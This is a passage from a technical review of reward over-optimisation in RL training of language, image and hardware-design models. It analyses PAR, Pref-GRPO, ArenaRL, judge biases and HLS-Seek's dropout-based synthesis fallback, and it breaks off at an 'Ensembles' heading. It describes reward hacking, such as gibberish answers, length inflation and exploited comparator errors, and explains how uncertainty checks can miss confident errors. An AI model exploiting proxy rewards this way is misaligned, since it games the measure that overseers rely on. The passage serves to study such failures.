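They derive this from a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits apply. A policy that may move only $K$ away from its starting point can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information is. The data sets the other limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any other answer. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, and the expected maximum of that many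 normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. (The full formula also accounts for the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.)

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, $K$, should grow at the same rate as $\log M$, because a smaller $K$ leaves information unused and a larger one mostly exploits the proxy's errors.

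To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

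This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root specifically. $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same test and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also reweighted the sampled answers as an idealised form of reinforcement learning would, and got similar results, but they didn't train any policies.

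Applied to hardware, the derivation implies that the limit on the gain depends on how many different designs the comparisons cover. HLS-Seek's comparator was trained on about 394 pairs per application, which may come from only 29 or so designs. If it could judge only those designs, the best choice would be about 2.0 standard deviations above average. If every pair had used two new designs, there would be 788 to choose from, and the best would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. These figures aren't predictions, because a real comparator also generalises to designs it wasn't trained on, but they show why reusing designs in many pairs adds less information than the number of pairs suggests.

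### Over-optimisation in recent training runs

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward follows one of four patterns as optimisation increases: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

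In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO on an ordinary reward model, and its answers got worse while the proxy reward kept rising. After one pass over the data, its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was only 0.1%, as judged by another language model; 50% would mean no change. The decline may be less severe with GRPO, which lacks the second network that Fu and colleagues think caused much of PPO's instability.

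GRPO can still over-optimise a proxy badly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy that rewards surface features. Its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, while its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, although the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. This proxy was much cruder than a comparator trained on real outcomes, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about HLS-Seek.

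*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a more gradual decline when the reward comes from grading answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 percentage points from its peak. In both cases the gold score came from different questions than those used in training, so the declines also reflect how poorly the learned behaviour transferred.

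DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when training moves the policy far from its reference, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Why high pair accuracy does not prevent it

HLS-Seek's comparator is right on 99.53% of its test pairs, but it could still be over-optimised. That accuracy is an average over a particular set of pairs, and training changes which pairs the comparator has to judge.

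Suppose designs with a certain pattern are always worse than designs without it, but the comparator always prefers them. It judges every other pair correctly. If a share $q$ of the policy's candidates contains the pattern, a random pair has exactly one such design with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the comparator gets all of those pairs wrong:

| Candidates with the pattern | Pairs judged correctly |
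|---|---|
| 0.25% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99.75% | 99.5% |

The comparator looks excellent at the start. A run like HLS-Seek's samples about 50,000 candidates, so around 125 of them would contain the pattern even if the policy never changed. Each of these would beat every ordinary design in its group, so GRPO would make the pattern more common in later groups.

In the last row, once nearly every candidate has the pattern, the comparator is again right on 99.5% of the policy's pairs, although almost every design is now bad. An engineer who measured accuracy only at the end of training would miss the flaw. Measuring it throughout training, or comparing the final designs with earlier ones, would reveal it.

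Experiments with reward models for chat give similar results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well. The two findings may be compatible, because Gao's proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model, so they may have made similar mistakes, whereas reward models from different sources can reach the same accuracy with very different mistakes.

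Accuracy is also a poor predictor of how fast a policy will improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can improve true reward much more slowly than the less accurate one. This happens when the more accurate model gives the initial policy's outputs nearly equal rewards. GRPO would probably offset part of this effect, since it divides by the spread of the rewards, but it can't correct a wrong ranking.

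### Pragma combinations that the comparator has not seen

A hardware comparator is exposed to this problem because its training data covers so few of the possible designs. If a kernel has a million possible versions, 29 variants cover about 0.003% of them. HLS-Seek's search also favoured promising settings, so some kinds of bad design may be especially rare in the data.

Unrolling a loop, for example, may help only if the programmer also splits the array across several memories. Suppose the search soon settled on this combination, so that almost every training design with a loop unrolled eight times also had a split array. The comparator could then learn that unrolling by eight makes a circuit fast, and its training and test pairs would not expose the error. If the policy unrolls the loop without splitting the array, the circuit is larger and hardly faster, but the comparator may still rank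 it first in its group. The policy would then learn to unroll loops whether or not the memory can supply data fast enough.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers usually rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy near the samples its reward model learned from. In HLS-Seek, the reward model's training samples came from a search, not from the policy, so a policy that stays near the starting policy won't necessarily stay near those samples.

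How far HLS-Seek over-optimises its comparator is unknown. Zou and colleagues plot the proxy reward during training but not the synthesis results of the same designs. A brief literature search found no curve of proxy score against true quality for any hardware comparator, although it could have missed one.

Such a curve would be easier to produce for hardware than for chat, because the synthesis tool can serve as the gold model. Synthesising 100 designs from each of ten checkpoints would take about 17 hours at one minute per design. The proxy score would have to come from a frozen copy of the comparator, because HLS-Seek keeps updating its comparator, and use a fixed set of opponents, because win rates within a group can't show progress.

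The final circuits can't replace this measurement, because a policy can be well past its peak and still be better than when it started. On Gao's best-of-n curve, for instance, the gain stays positive until the policy is twice as far from its starting point as it was at the peak. HLS-Seek's policy has the lowest latency on 19 of 30 kernels, so training probably improved speed overall, but an earlier checkpoint might have written better circuits.

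## Whether comparing resists over-optimisation better than scoring

Researchers who train with comparisons often claim that the resulting rewards are harder to exploit than pointwise scores. Wang and colleagues make this argument for image generation, and Zhang and colleagues make it for agents that plan trips. Zhou and colleagues have their judge compare mathematical solutions in pairs, partly because they think a policy can learn to sway pointwise judges with length, formatting and cautious wording.

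Three arguments support the claim that comparing resists over-optimisation better than scoring. A win rate can't exceed 1, so no exploit can earn an enormous reward. A judge may also make fewer random errors when it compares two similar candidates than when it rates each alone. Finally, a comparison cancels any bias that affects both candidates equally. For example, if a judge overrates long answers, that bias doesn't decide the winner when both answers are equally long.

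GRPO already gets most of that last benefit from pointwise scores by subtracting the group mean. Neither method removes a bias that favours some candidates in a group over others.

Evidence that comparisons are less noisy than scores doesn't show that they are harder to exploit, because random errors partly cancel over many updates, whereas a steady bias doesn't.

### The same reward model with and without comparisons

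Fu and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, because they kept the reward model fixed and changed only how its scores became rewards. In their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), the starting model first writes $M$ reference answers to each prompt. If the reward model gives the policy's answer a score of $r$ and the reference answers scores of $r_1, \dots, r_M$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(r - r_m)$$

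The PAR reward is the answer's average probability of beating the reference answers under the Bradley-Terry model. PAR uses ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well. Because the reference answers stay the same, the average PAR reward can rise during training, unlike the average win rate within a GRPO group.

The table adds other rewards to the previous section's PPO experiment on a two-billion-parameter model. The length-adjusted win rates against the starting model come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark:

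| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores produced some strange answers. One policy responded to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a nearly meaningless string of technical and space-related words. Another policy was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and its answer praised the beaches but gave no prices.

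The rescaled score uses no reference answers, yet it achieved most of PAR's improvement. A fixed ceiling on the raw score and a stronger KL penalty also reduced the hacking. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from limiting the reward, not from comparing answers. The clipped score is limited too, but its limits rise with the policy's average score, which probably explains why it failed.

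The reference answers do help. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate of the policy with rescaled scores declined, while PAR's stayed high. Applying the logistic function to the raw score without a reference also worked much worse than PAR with a single reference. Subtracting the reference score starts the policy at zero, where the logistic curve is steepest, so it learns quickly.

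PAR had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy near its peak quality for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less. This is useful when nobody can measure true quality during training, but raising the peak would be a greater benefit.

PAR helped much less with GRPO. When an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate also fell, but ended near 62%. On a Qwen model, raw scores did slightly better than PAR (84% against 81%), and on two Gemma models both rewards were fairly stable.

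Group normalisation probably explains part of the difference, along with GRPO's lack of PPO's second network. If training raises the four example kernels' scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 by 6 each while the reference stays at 0, A's lead over B is still 0.5 in raw score but only 0.0006 in PAR reward. In PPO, the KL penalty can easily outweigh a gain this small. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which raises A's lead to 0.26, compared with 0.68 for raw scores. PAR still weakens the incentive, but by a factor of less than three, instead of more than 800 without the division.

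Two of the paper's authors also compared 200 answers from a PAR run with reference answers. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the language-model judge's 68.5%. This supports the PAR results but doesn't test the reported decline with raw scores, because the sample contained no answers from those runs.

### Images from Pref-GRPO

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with different rewards. The oversaturated images mentioned earlier came from training on the pointwise reward model HPSv2, with the collapse at around step 160. The unnaturally dark ones came from UnifiedReward, another pointwise model. Adding a score for how well the image matches the prompt reduced the problem with HPSv2 but did not eliminate it. The sample images from Pref-GRPO, which uses win rates from a pairwise judge, show neither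 fault.

UniGenBench and GenEval test whether images contain what the prompt asks for, and PickScore and ImageReward are learned measures of image quality that played no part in training:

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
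| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO beats training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. But its judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from UnifiedReward, so this comparison changes the model as well as the method. Turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates gained only 0.70 points, about an eighth of the total, and a gain that small could be chance. The rest came with the new judge, which may do better because it sees both images together or because it is a better model. Having UnifiedReward-Think score one image at a time would separate these explanations.

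Wang and colleagues argue that the switch from scores to relative preferences is the main stabilising factor, because the drift towards dark images was much weaker when they trained on win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores. The policy trained on win rates also ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the one trained on the scores directly (3.20 against 3.14), so it didn't avoid dark images just by optimising the proxy less.

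However, converting scores into wins doesn't change which image the reward model prefers. If UnifiedReward favours the darker of two otherwise equal images, the darker one still wins. The conversion may only have slowed the drift, which would then appear in a longer run. With HPSv2, the collapse took about 160 steps to appear, so a test that stopped at step 100 could have missed it.

The independent measures don't resolve this, because they don't detect some of the faults. The HPSv2 policy scores higher than the starting model on both PickScore and ImageReward, although its images are visibly oversaturated. Either these measures don't penalise oversaturation, or the figures come from a checkpoint before the collapse. The damage from HPSv2 does show up on UniGenBench, where the style score falls from 83.9 to 75.2. But the UnifiedReward policy scores higher than the starting model on that benchmark,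 presumably because an image can be too dark and still contain everything in the prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, does the grading on UniGenBench. Five annotators checked 400 of its verdicts, and the majority agreed with 83% of them. The annotators didn't compare images from the differently trained generators, which would have tested more directly how much reward hacking remained.

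Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This shows that the method tolerates random errors but not that it tolerates bias. If an image would normally have a win rate of $w$, random reversals change it on average to

$$0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w$$

The images keep the same order on average, and group normalisation cancels the factor of 0.8. A judge that overrated dark images would change the order, always in their favour.

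### Noisy scores for similar trip plans

Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with random errors. As their agent improves, its trip plans become more alike, and a language-model judge gives them similar scores, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the researchers had the judge score each plan repeatedly, a single plan's scores varied about as much as the scores of different plans within a group.

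Taken literally, the result is even worse for pointwise scoring than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The spread within a group comes from one round of scoring, so it already includes the judge's random errors. If those errors vary as much as the scores do, they could account for the entire spread. But the measurement covers plans for only one example query, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the same measurement for pairwise verdicts. The result suggests that pointwise scores are noisy, but it isn't evidence that comparisons are less noisy.

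Their training results are more impressive. The first two columns show how often each agent's output beat a reference output, and the last is an average score on writing benchmarks:

| Training | Trip planning | Research reports | Valid research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

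GRPO with pointwise scores didn't improve trip planning. The win rates for research reports include only valid answers, and many of the agents' attempts hit the length limit before producing one. If invalid answers count as losses, the supervised agent wins about 5% of the time, the GRPO agent 4% and the ArenaRL agent 64%.

Several differences besides the comparisons could explain part of this gap. The pointwise judge saw only the final answer, whereas ArenaRL's judge also saw the agent's reasoning and searches. It could therefore reward efficient searching, which would help the agent finish before running out of room.

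ArenaRL also used more judge calls: 60 for each group of 16 candidates, compared with 16 for pointwise scoring. With 60 calls, a pointwise judge could score each candidate almost four times, and averaging those scores would roughly halve the random error. A fair test would give both methods the same number of calls and the same information.

Qwen3-Max, the language model that judged plans during ArenaRL's training, was also one of the two evaluators, so the policy may have gained partly by learning that model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues report that language-model and human verdicts agreed 73.9% of the time, and they take this as a sign that the gains do not reflect only one judge's preferences. That is reasonable, but the verdicts still differed about a quarter of the time, and in those cases a policy could score well with the judge without producing plans that people prefer. On data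 from the map service Amap, where search accuracy can be checked directly, ArenaRL raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, but this test did not include an agent trained with pointwise scores for comparison.

None of these results shows a pointwise score rising while quality falls. In trip planning, the GRPO agent stagnated, which is what random errors would cause. ArenaRL is therefore evidence that comparisons can provide a more useful training signal, but it hardly tests whether they resist exploitation.

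The role-playing experiments of Cao and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they measure a quality that training can damage. The table shows scores for a three-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Consistency with the character's style | Basic answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 4.88 | 2.51 |
| Pairwise rewards without the diversity bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 |

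Both kinds of reward improved style and made the basic answers worse, though pairwise rewards halved the decline. The advantage also depends on the model. With the diversity bonus included, pairwise training preserved more of the basic quality than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model (2.82 against 2.44), but scored lower than GRPO on a 0.6-billion-parameter model (2.25 against 2.99).

### An exploit can win every comparison

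The case against comparison as a safeguard is strongest for a Siamese comparator like the one in HLS-Seek, because errors in its scores carry over uncorrected to its win rates. If it overrates a coding pattern by enough, a design with that pattern beats every design without it in its group and receives a reward close to 1.

Nor does the habit lose its advantage as it spreads. Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's designs have the habit. They always beat ordinary designs, and two designs of the same kind each have a 50% chance of winning. The expected win rates are

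$$\text{with the habit: } (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } \frac{1-q}{2}$$

The difference is always 0.5, whether the habit appears in 1% of designs or 99%. The limit on the reward prevents any single update from being too large, but many moderate updates in the same direction are enough to make the habit universal.

Win rates within a group also don't level off as PAR does, because they compare outputs with each other rather than with a fixed reference. Suppose the comparator adds 1 to a design's score each time the policy doubles the number of copies of an unrolled loop, even when the circuit gets no faster. A design with 64 copies scores 6 above the original, and one with 128 copies scores 7 above it. They beat the original with probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999, so the last doubling adds almost nothing to the win probability. But when the two are compared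 with each other, the larger design wins with a probability of 0.73, and the same is true of every further doubling.

PAR's opponents stay fixed, so a policy that already beats them gains little by beating them by more. In a round robin, the opponents come from the current policy and become more extreme along with it. Adding fixed opponents to HLS-Seek, such as designs with known synthesis results, would reduce the incentive to take an exploit further, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo part of the effect. It would also reduce the reward for real improvements once the policy was well ahead of those designs.

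A judge that processes both candidates together can do more than a Siamese comparator. For example, it might detect that the longer answer merely repeats the shorter one. Pref-GRPO's large gain with a separate pairwise judge is consistent with this, but that judge has its own biases.

### Biases and cycles in language-model judges

Some language-model judges favour whichever answer comes first in the prompt. Suppose answer A deserves a score 0.5 higher than B's, so it should win with probability 0.62, but the judge adds 1 to the score of the first answer. A then wins with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. Judging in both orders and averaging the two probabilities gives 0.60, which removes almost all of the error.

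Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both judge each pair in two orders, but neither group measures how much the second call helps. They don't report how often swapping the order changed the winner, or the result of training with a single order. Zhou and colleagues make a single call in random order, which turns order bias into random error but doesn't remove it from any one verdict.

Order bias is also less of a danger for over-optimisation than other biases, because the policy can't control where its answer appears. It can write longer answers or adopt a style that the judge favours, and swapping the order doesn't remove those biases. Suppose A deserves a score 0.5 higher than B, but B is longer and the judge adds 1 to the longer answer's score. B then scores 0.5 above A in both orders. The two verdicts will often agree on B, so a check for agreement would tend to keep the error.

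Length remained a problem even with PAR. In Fu and colleagues' experiment on the two-billion-parameter model, training on raw scores more than doubled the average length of an answer, while with PAR it grew by 34%. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since PAR's win rate was high even after adjusting for length. Training on a reward model built to separate quality from length did far worse, producing answers four times as long as the starting model's and a win rate of zero.

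Cao and colleagues use a length rule that targets this bias directly, but they don't report a run without it, so the rule's effect is unknown.

Agreement with people gives a rough idea of how reliable these judges are. On the 200 pairs from the PAR run, the judge, GPT-5-nano, agreed with each of the two human annotators about 75% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (78%). But agreement rates don't show whether the judge's errors are random or favour something that a policy could learn to produce.

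A judge's preferences can also form a cycle, even without order bias. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8, and training moves the policy from A to C, then to B and back to A. An engineer who compares each checkpoint with the previous one will see an 80% win rate every time, even though the policy ends up where it started. Comparing every checkpoint with A instead gives win rates of 80%, 20% and 50%, which makes the lack of progress obvious.

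## Uncertainty estimates, real synthesis and other safeguards

If the comparator overrates a coding habit, its rewards keep reinforcing that habit in the policy until another source of information corrects them. In HLS-Seek, that source is the synthesis tool, which the training code runs on a candidate when its comparator score is unstable.

### How HLS-Seek decides when to synthesise

The comparator contains three dropout layers, each of which switches off a random 20% of its units. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but Zou and colleagues leave it on while the comparator scores candidates, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. It works as follows:

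1. The comparator scores each candidate ten times, with a different random set of units switched off each time.
2. The code computes the variance of the ten scores.
3. If the variance exceeds 0.1, the code runs Vitis HLS on that candidate and uses the result in the quality reward. This is fallback synthesis.
4. The code stores the result in a replay buffer, a growing collection of past examples.
5. Every 100 steps, the code retrains the comparator on the buffer with 50 small updates, at a fifth of the original learning rate.

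The thinned-out networks' scores should be close together for designs like those in the training data and further apart for unfamiliar ones. If a design scores 1.9 in half of the passes and 2.1 in the other half, the variance is 0.01 and the comparator's score is kept. If it scores 1.5 and 2.5, the variance is 0.25 and the tool runs.

Early in training, over 55% of candidates trigger real synthesis. The rate falls below 5% after about 4,500 of the 12,500 steps. Synthesis takes about 180 seconds per group, or 45 seconds per candidate. The 42 hours of fallback would therefore be enough time for roughly 3,400 synthesis runs, about 7% of all candidates.

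### Errors that the variance misses

The synthesis tool does not run when the thinned-out networks all make the same error. In the earlier example, almost every training design with a loop unrolled eight times also had a split array. All ten thinned-out networks come from one network trained on those designs, so all ten may have learned that unrolling by eight is good. A design that unrolls the loop without splitting the array might then score between 2.9 and 3.1 in every pass. Its variance would be below 0.01, so the tool would not run and the design would win its group.

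Training can make such errors more common. Suppose the comparator overrates two habits equally, but its scores are unstable for only one of them. Fallback synthesis reveals that this habit is overrated, so it no longer earns extra reward. The other habit keeps its high reward, so the policy learns it even though the safeguard can't detect it. Retraining doesn't directly correct this, because the replay buffer contains only designs with unstable scores.

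The effect of the 0.1 threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Longer training tends to spread the scores out, and doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but quadruples every variance. Zou and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.1 or report how often the comparator is wrong above and below it.

Another problem is that the reward depends on the difference between two scores, while the safeguard looks at each score separately. For candidates $i$ and $j$,

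$$\text{Var}(s_i - s_j) = \text{Var}(s_i) + \text{Var}(s_j) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0.5 in half of the passes, and A scores 2 and B scores 1.5 in the other half. Each score has a variance of 0.25, so the code synthesises both candidates. But both scores shift by the same amount, so A leads by exactly 0.5 in every pass and the variance of the difference is zero.

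The opposite case is more dangerous. If each score has a variance of 0.09 and one rises whenever the other falls by the same amount, neither candidate triggers synthesis, but the difference has a variance of 0.36. With an average lead of 0.3 and normally distributed differences, A would lose to B in about 31% of passes. (Shifts can cancel or add up in this way only if the code switches off the same units for both candidates in a pass, which Zou and colleagues don't specify.)

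Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more general version of this objection in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores makes no difference in Bradley-Terry training, so two reward models can disagree on every score and still agree on every comparison. The uncertainty of a single score is therefore not well defined.

Xu and colleagues instead train a comparator that takes both answers as input together. They estimate its uncertainty from how far each pair lies from the training data, and send uncertain pairs to a language model that reasons before it judges. On two benchmarks, the comparator was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty. Sending the uncertain pairs to the language model raised accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, and also gave better results in training chat models with the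 combined reward.

This is good evidence that selective fallback can work, at least with a pairwise measure of uncertainty. HLS-Seek could add such a measure with almost no extra computation by taking the variance of the ten score differences. That would fix the problem of common shifts, but it would still miss confident errors.

### How one synthesis result enters a comparison

Suppose that in a group of four, A, B, C and D, only A triggers synthesis. The tool reports A's cycles and components, but the other three have only comparator scores, which can't be compared directly with A's results. Zou and colleagues write that the code uses the synthesis result to compute the reward, but they don't fully explain how.

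The code could synthesise the other three candidates too, but then one unstable score would require four tool runs. It could compare A with stored designs for the same kernel, but A's reward would then be based on different comparisons from the other candidates' rewards. If the stored designs were mostly slow, A would get a high reward for beating them. Or the code could use real results only when both candidates in a pair have them, but then a single result would have no effect until the comparator was next retrained.

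Even when both designs in a pair have real results, applying the training labels directly can distort their win rates. For a trade-off, those labels are 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. If the comparator would have given the two designs 0.75 and 0.25, each would lose about 0.08 from its win rate in a group of four working candidates, merely because the tool had run on it.

### Why the fallback rate falls

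Zou and colleagues describe the falling rate as a sign that the system corrects itself. The comparator may have learned to judge the policy's designs. But it may also have become more stable without becoming more accurate, either because the policy narrowed its output to a few familiar kinds of design or because retraining shrank the scale of the scores.

Saved candidates and saved comparators from both ends of training would help to separate these explanations:

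| Share of candidates that trigger synthesis | Early candidates | Late candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparator | over 55% | not reported |
| Final comparator | not reported | under 5% |

If the original comparator also has stable scores on the late candidates, the policy has moved towards already familiar designs. If the final comparator has stable scores on the early candidates, retraining has changed the comparator. Synthesising some of those early candidates would show whether it has become more accurate.

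The amount of retraining is small. The code makes 6,250 updates over 12,500 steps (125 rounds of 50), whereas 20 passes over 398,734 pairs in batches of 16 take about 500,000 updates. The retraining may still produce a better comparator, because a few hundred updates on new kinds of design can change a network considerably.

Zou and colleagues report no run without the safeguard, so its effect on reward hacking is unknown. Their ablations replace the whole method with DPO or with real synthesis for every candidate. A run with the comparator alone would show whether falling back on real synthesis matters, and a run that synthesised the same number of randomly chosen candidates would show whether choosing them by variance is better than choosing at random.

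The comparison with random selection matters because earlier results are mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), who used disagreement among language reward models to choose which new examples to label. This worked no better than choosing at random. Xu and colleagues did beat random selection, but they used uncertainty to choose which verdicts to replace. HLS-Seek uses one variance both to replace verdicts and to choose training examples, and it may be more useful for replacing verdicts.

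### PRISM's selection procedure and results

Abdollahi and colleagues use uncertainty differently in PRISM, their system for rewriting Verilog modules. They train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Each starts from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. Each round then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4.0 writes candidate rewrites from 15 strategies, such as sharing an adder between branches that never run together.
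2. PRISM discards candidates that fail to compile or give different outputs from the original on the tests.
3. The five models score the rest. A candidate's priority is its average score plus 0.5 times the variance of the five scores.
4. PRISM picks ten candidates with high priority, subtracting a penalty for similarity between them, and synthesises those ten.
5. It adds a synthesised design to an archive if no other design there dominates it on area, power and delay, and removes any design that the new one dominates.
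6. The best designs in the archive become starting points for further rewrites.

Disagreement raises a candidate's priority here. A rewrite with an average score of 0.9 and a variance of 0.4 has a priority of 1.10, while one with an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.1 has a priority of 1.05. This makes sense because selected rewrites are then measured, which keeps bad ones out of the archive.

Shifts shared by all candidates also do less harm when we rank the candidates than when we use a fixed threshold. If the five models' outputs differ only by a constant across the whole module, every rewrite gets the same bonus and the order doesn't change.

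Abdollahi and colleagues report average reductions on a benchmark of small Verilog modules, using the same reward models for three manufacturing technologies:

| Technology | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 23.6% | 25.1% | 20.6% |
| 15 nm | 22.6% | 24.6% | 21.2% |
| 7 nm | 22.8% | 26.0% | 20.5% |

The similar gains are encouraging, but the synthesis tool picks the final designs separately for each technology, so the reward models only need to supply a reasonable shortlist. The fixed-point adder and subtractor, whose areas fell by over 90%, also raise the averages noticeably. Without them, the average gains at 45 nm drop to about 19.7% for area, 21.3% for power and 17.1% for delay.

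PPA-RTL, one of the earlier systems in Zou and colleagues' comparison, saves slightly more area (25.2%) but less power (20.0%). They describe it as trained with DPO, so their own failed DPO run doesn't show that DPO is unsuitable for hardware.

The ablations give the best utility that each version reached with the same number of synthesis runs, where 0 is the original design:

| Version | Best utility |
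|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 0.98 |
| Without the similarity penalty | 0.92 |
| Without removal of duplicates and normalisation | 0.90 |
| With a single rewriting strategy | 0.85 |
| With a simple heuristic instead of the reward models | 0.79 |
| With random choice among working candidates | 0.72 |
| Without compilation and test checks | 0.60 |

Choosing at random still reaches almost three quarters of the full utility, so most of the gain comes from GPT-4.0's rewrites, the tests and real synthesis, though the learned selection adds a useful amount. The similarity penalty contributes only 0.06, and Abdollahi and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

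They also don't test the method without the uncertainty bonus or with one model instead of five. They chose the bonus's weight of 0.5 by testing settings on separate modules, but this is weak evidence that the bonus helps because they don't say whether they tried a weight of zero.

### Discounting uncertain scores

If the tool is too slow to run even occasionally, the training code can give uncertain candidates less weight. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for GRPO. It illustrates the problem with a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and a concise, useful one scores 8. The group mean is 9, so the bad answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15.

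Their reward model predicts a range for each answer instead of a single score, and the method gives less weight to answers with wide ranges. They report less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three chat datasets. The approach needs no extra measurements, but it can't correct a range that is narrow but wrong. The guarantee that the ranges contain the true reward also depends on new answers resembling the calibration data, which becomes less likely as reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.

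### KL penalties and early stopping

In the gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, although the penalty raised the proxy score. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

A stronger penalty can still improve a run that would otherwise over-optimise the proxy. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 in a PPO run, the proxy reward fell and the win rate rose. This is compatible with Gao's result, because the weaker penalty had let the policy train past its peak.

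It is hard to know how much divergence is too much. In the scaling law from Aouad and colleagues, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. A penalty weight like HLS-Seek's 0.02 doesn't determine the divergence, and Zou and colleagues don't report what divergence their policy reached. Even a low divergence would not guarantee good performance, since the legal reasoning model described earlier lost much of its accuracy at a logged divergence below 0.01.

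Early stopping can prevent a large loss of quality if an engineer knows when to stop. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO run on Llama, stopping at about step 1,700, before the win rate began to fall, would have preserved 16 percentage points. They suggest stopping when the PAR reward, which compares answers with fixed reference answers, levels off. This avoids repeated outside evaluations, but the evidence for it comes mainly from PPO runs, and in the Llama run quality declined with PAR too.

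HLS-Seek's own reward curve can't provide this signal, because it would level off near 0.5 even if the circuits were getting worse.

### Ensembles

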